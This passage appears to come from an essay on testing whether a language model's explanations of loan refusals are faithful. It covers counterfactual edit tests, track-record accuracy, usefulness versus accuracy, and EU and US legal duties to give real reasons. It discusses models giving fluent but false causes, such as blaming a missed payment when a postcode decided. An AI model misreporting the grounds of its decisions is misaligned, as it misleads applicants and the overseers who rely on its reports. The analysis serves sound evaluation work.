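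| Version of the file | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Original, March payment missed | 24 (80%) |
| March payment on time | 9 (30%) |
| Missed payment described in other words | 23 (77%) |
| March payment marked as missed through the bank's own error | 11 (37%) |
| Original with a different reference number | 25 (83%) |

Rewording the missed payment or changing the reference number makes almost no difference to refusals, so the model is not reacting to a particular word or to just any edit. When the bank was at fault, refusals fall nearly as far as when the applicant paid on time. The decision seems to depend on whether the applicant herself failed to pay.

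Some facts are harder to change on their own. Suppose a bank charged a customer a late fee in April for her March payment. If the edited file shows the March payment as on time but still lists the fee, it contradicts itself, and the contradiction may affect the model's output. Deleting the fee too makes the file consistent but changes two facts at once.

The test can also miss a cause when several causes are each sufficient. Suppose another applicant has a missed payment and heavy debts, either of which is enough for a refusal. The model refuses him in 29 of 30 runs. It still refuses him in 28 when the payment is on time and in 27 when the debts are gone, so neither factor seems to matter. Refusals fall to 3 in 30 only when the tester removes both. Testing combinations of factors solves this problem in simple cases, but ten factors already give 1,024 combinations.

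Herrewijnen and colleagues are too pessimistic about a test like this one when they conclude from such difficulties that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models' explanations. Repeated runs measure the randomness, and harmless edits such as the new reference number measure the model's sensitivity to wording. Unnatural edits and combined causes remain serious problems for long prompts but are manageable for a short file.

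For the first applicant, the results support the claim that the missed payment made refusal much more likely. They don't show that it was the only cause, since the model still refuses 30% of the time without it. Her postcode may account for some of those refusals, but the explanation gave the tester no reason to change it. A bank should therefore also test the factors that an explanation leaves out, starting with those the bank has promised to ignore.

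The results also don't show that the explanation was grounded, because a model that gave a missed payment as the reason for every refusal would have passed the same test.

### As testimony

Most applicants can't run the bank's model, so they have to decide whether to take its word. That is reasonable only if the model has a good record on questions of the same kind, which someone has to establish by testing a sample of its explanations. (If the bank promises that the explanation is correct, the applicant can rely on the bank's word, but the bank then needs the same record.)

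A high success rate doesn't show that a model's explanations depend on the actual causes. Suppose the bank tests the explanations of 200 refusals and finds that a missed payment was the main cause of 170 of them. A model that always gives a missed payment as the reason would be right 85% of the time, even though its explanation, like explainer C's, would be the same whatever the cause.

Now suppose a second model names the right cause for 150 of those 170 refusals and for 24 of the other 30. It is right 87% of the time, only slightly more often than the first. Suppose also that it blames something else in the 20 missed-payment cases it gets wrong, and a missed payment in the 6 other cases it gets wrong. When it names a cause other than a missed payment, it is right in 24 of 44 cases, or 55%, although only 15% of all refusals have such a cause. The applicant therefore learns something from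 its explanation that she couldn't have guessed from the bank's overall figures.

The bank should therefore measure accuracy separately for unusual refusals, where applicants most need an explanation.

A good record with one model or subject doesn't carry over to another, because how often explanations mislead varies between models and how much they help varies between subjects. A new version of the model needs a new record. The same model may also need one after the bank rewrites the model's instructions, or after the service stops keeping earlier reasoning in the conversation.

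### Whether usefulness can replace accuracy

Few readers can test an explanation, so asking whether it helps them may seem better. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue for judging self-explanations by their "actionability", meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They consider these explanations highly plausible and of questionable faithfulness, but potentially very useful. To measure usefulness, they propose comparing people's decisions with and without an explanation, including their accuracy, how long they take and how often people wrongly overrule the model. They have not yet run such experiments.

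An explanation that gives a false cause misleads the person who acts on it, even if it is clear and sensible. Suppose a model refuses an application and gives a missed payment as the reason, but the payment made no difference and the applicant's postcode decided the matter. If she spends a year paying every bill on time and applies again from the same address, the model will refuse her again.

Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it". They are less careful in their conclusion, where they ask researchers to stop treating plausibility and faithfulness as the primary objectives. On its own, that request could justify an explanation that sounds helpful but gives the wrong cause.

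An explanation has to give the true cause of the model's output only for some uses. A doctor who checks a suggested diagnosis against the patient's test results needs a good argument for it, and how the model reached it makes no difference to the patient. But an applicant who plans to reapply, or an engineer looking for a fault, needs to know what the model will do when something changes, so an explanation that gives a false cause is not useful to them. A survey asking applicants how helpful they found their explanations would miss this failure, because applicants discover the problem only when they apply again.

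A true explanation may still not help the applicant. She can't undo the missed March payment, but she can make the next twelve on time. The bank can test whether that would help by adding twelve punctual payments to her file and leaving the missed one in place. If refusals fall only from 80% to 75%, "pay on time from now on" is poor advice, even though "you missed your March payment" is a true explanation.

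Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest having the model put the results of other explanation methods into plain words. This avoids much of the difficulty because the model no longer has to identify the cause. The bank would run the counterfactual tests, and the model would write the letter from their results. The model may still omit a result or add a cause that the tests didn't show, so the researchers recommend restricting the format and checking the text before anyone relies on it.

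### Decisions that must come with reasons

The law requires reasons for some decisions. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about significant decisions that computers make about them without human involvement. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, however complex the system is. Changes to the GDPR were still heading into negotiations in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In the US, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers this rule, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (*Comment for 1002.9*). In May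 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular about applying the duty to complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty itself is in the regulation. Amendments to that regulation took effect in July 2026, and the three changes described in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not concern this duty.

A fluent justification does not satisfy either duty by itself, because the grounds it cites may be good ones that played no part in the refusal. In the EU case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the credit company had given her incorrect information, which suggested that her credit standing was very good when the assessment had found the opposite. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company had to explain how it reached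 the actual result. It added that a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. In the US, the CFPB gives the example of a scoring system that marks an applicant down for the age of her car. The lender must state that reason even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. A model asked to justify the refusal might well cite her income instead, which would sound more sensible but would not be the reason the law requires the lender to give.
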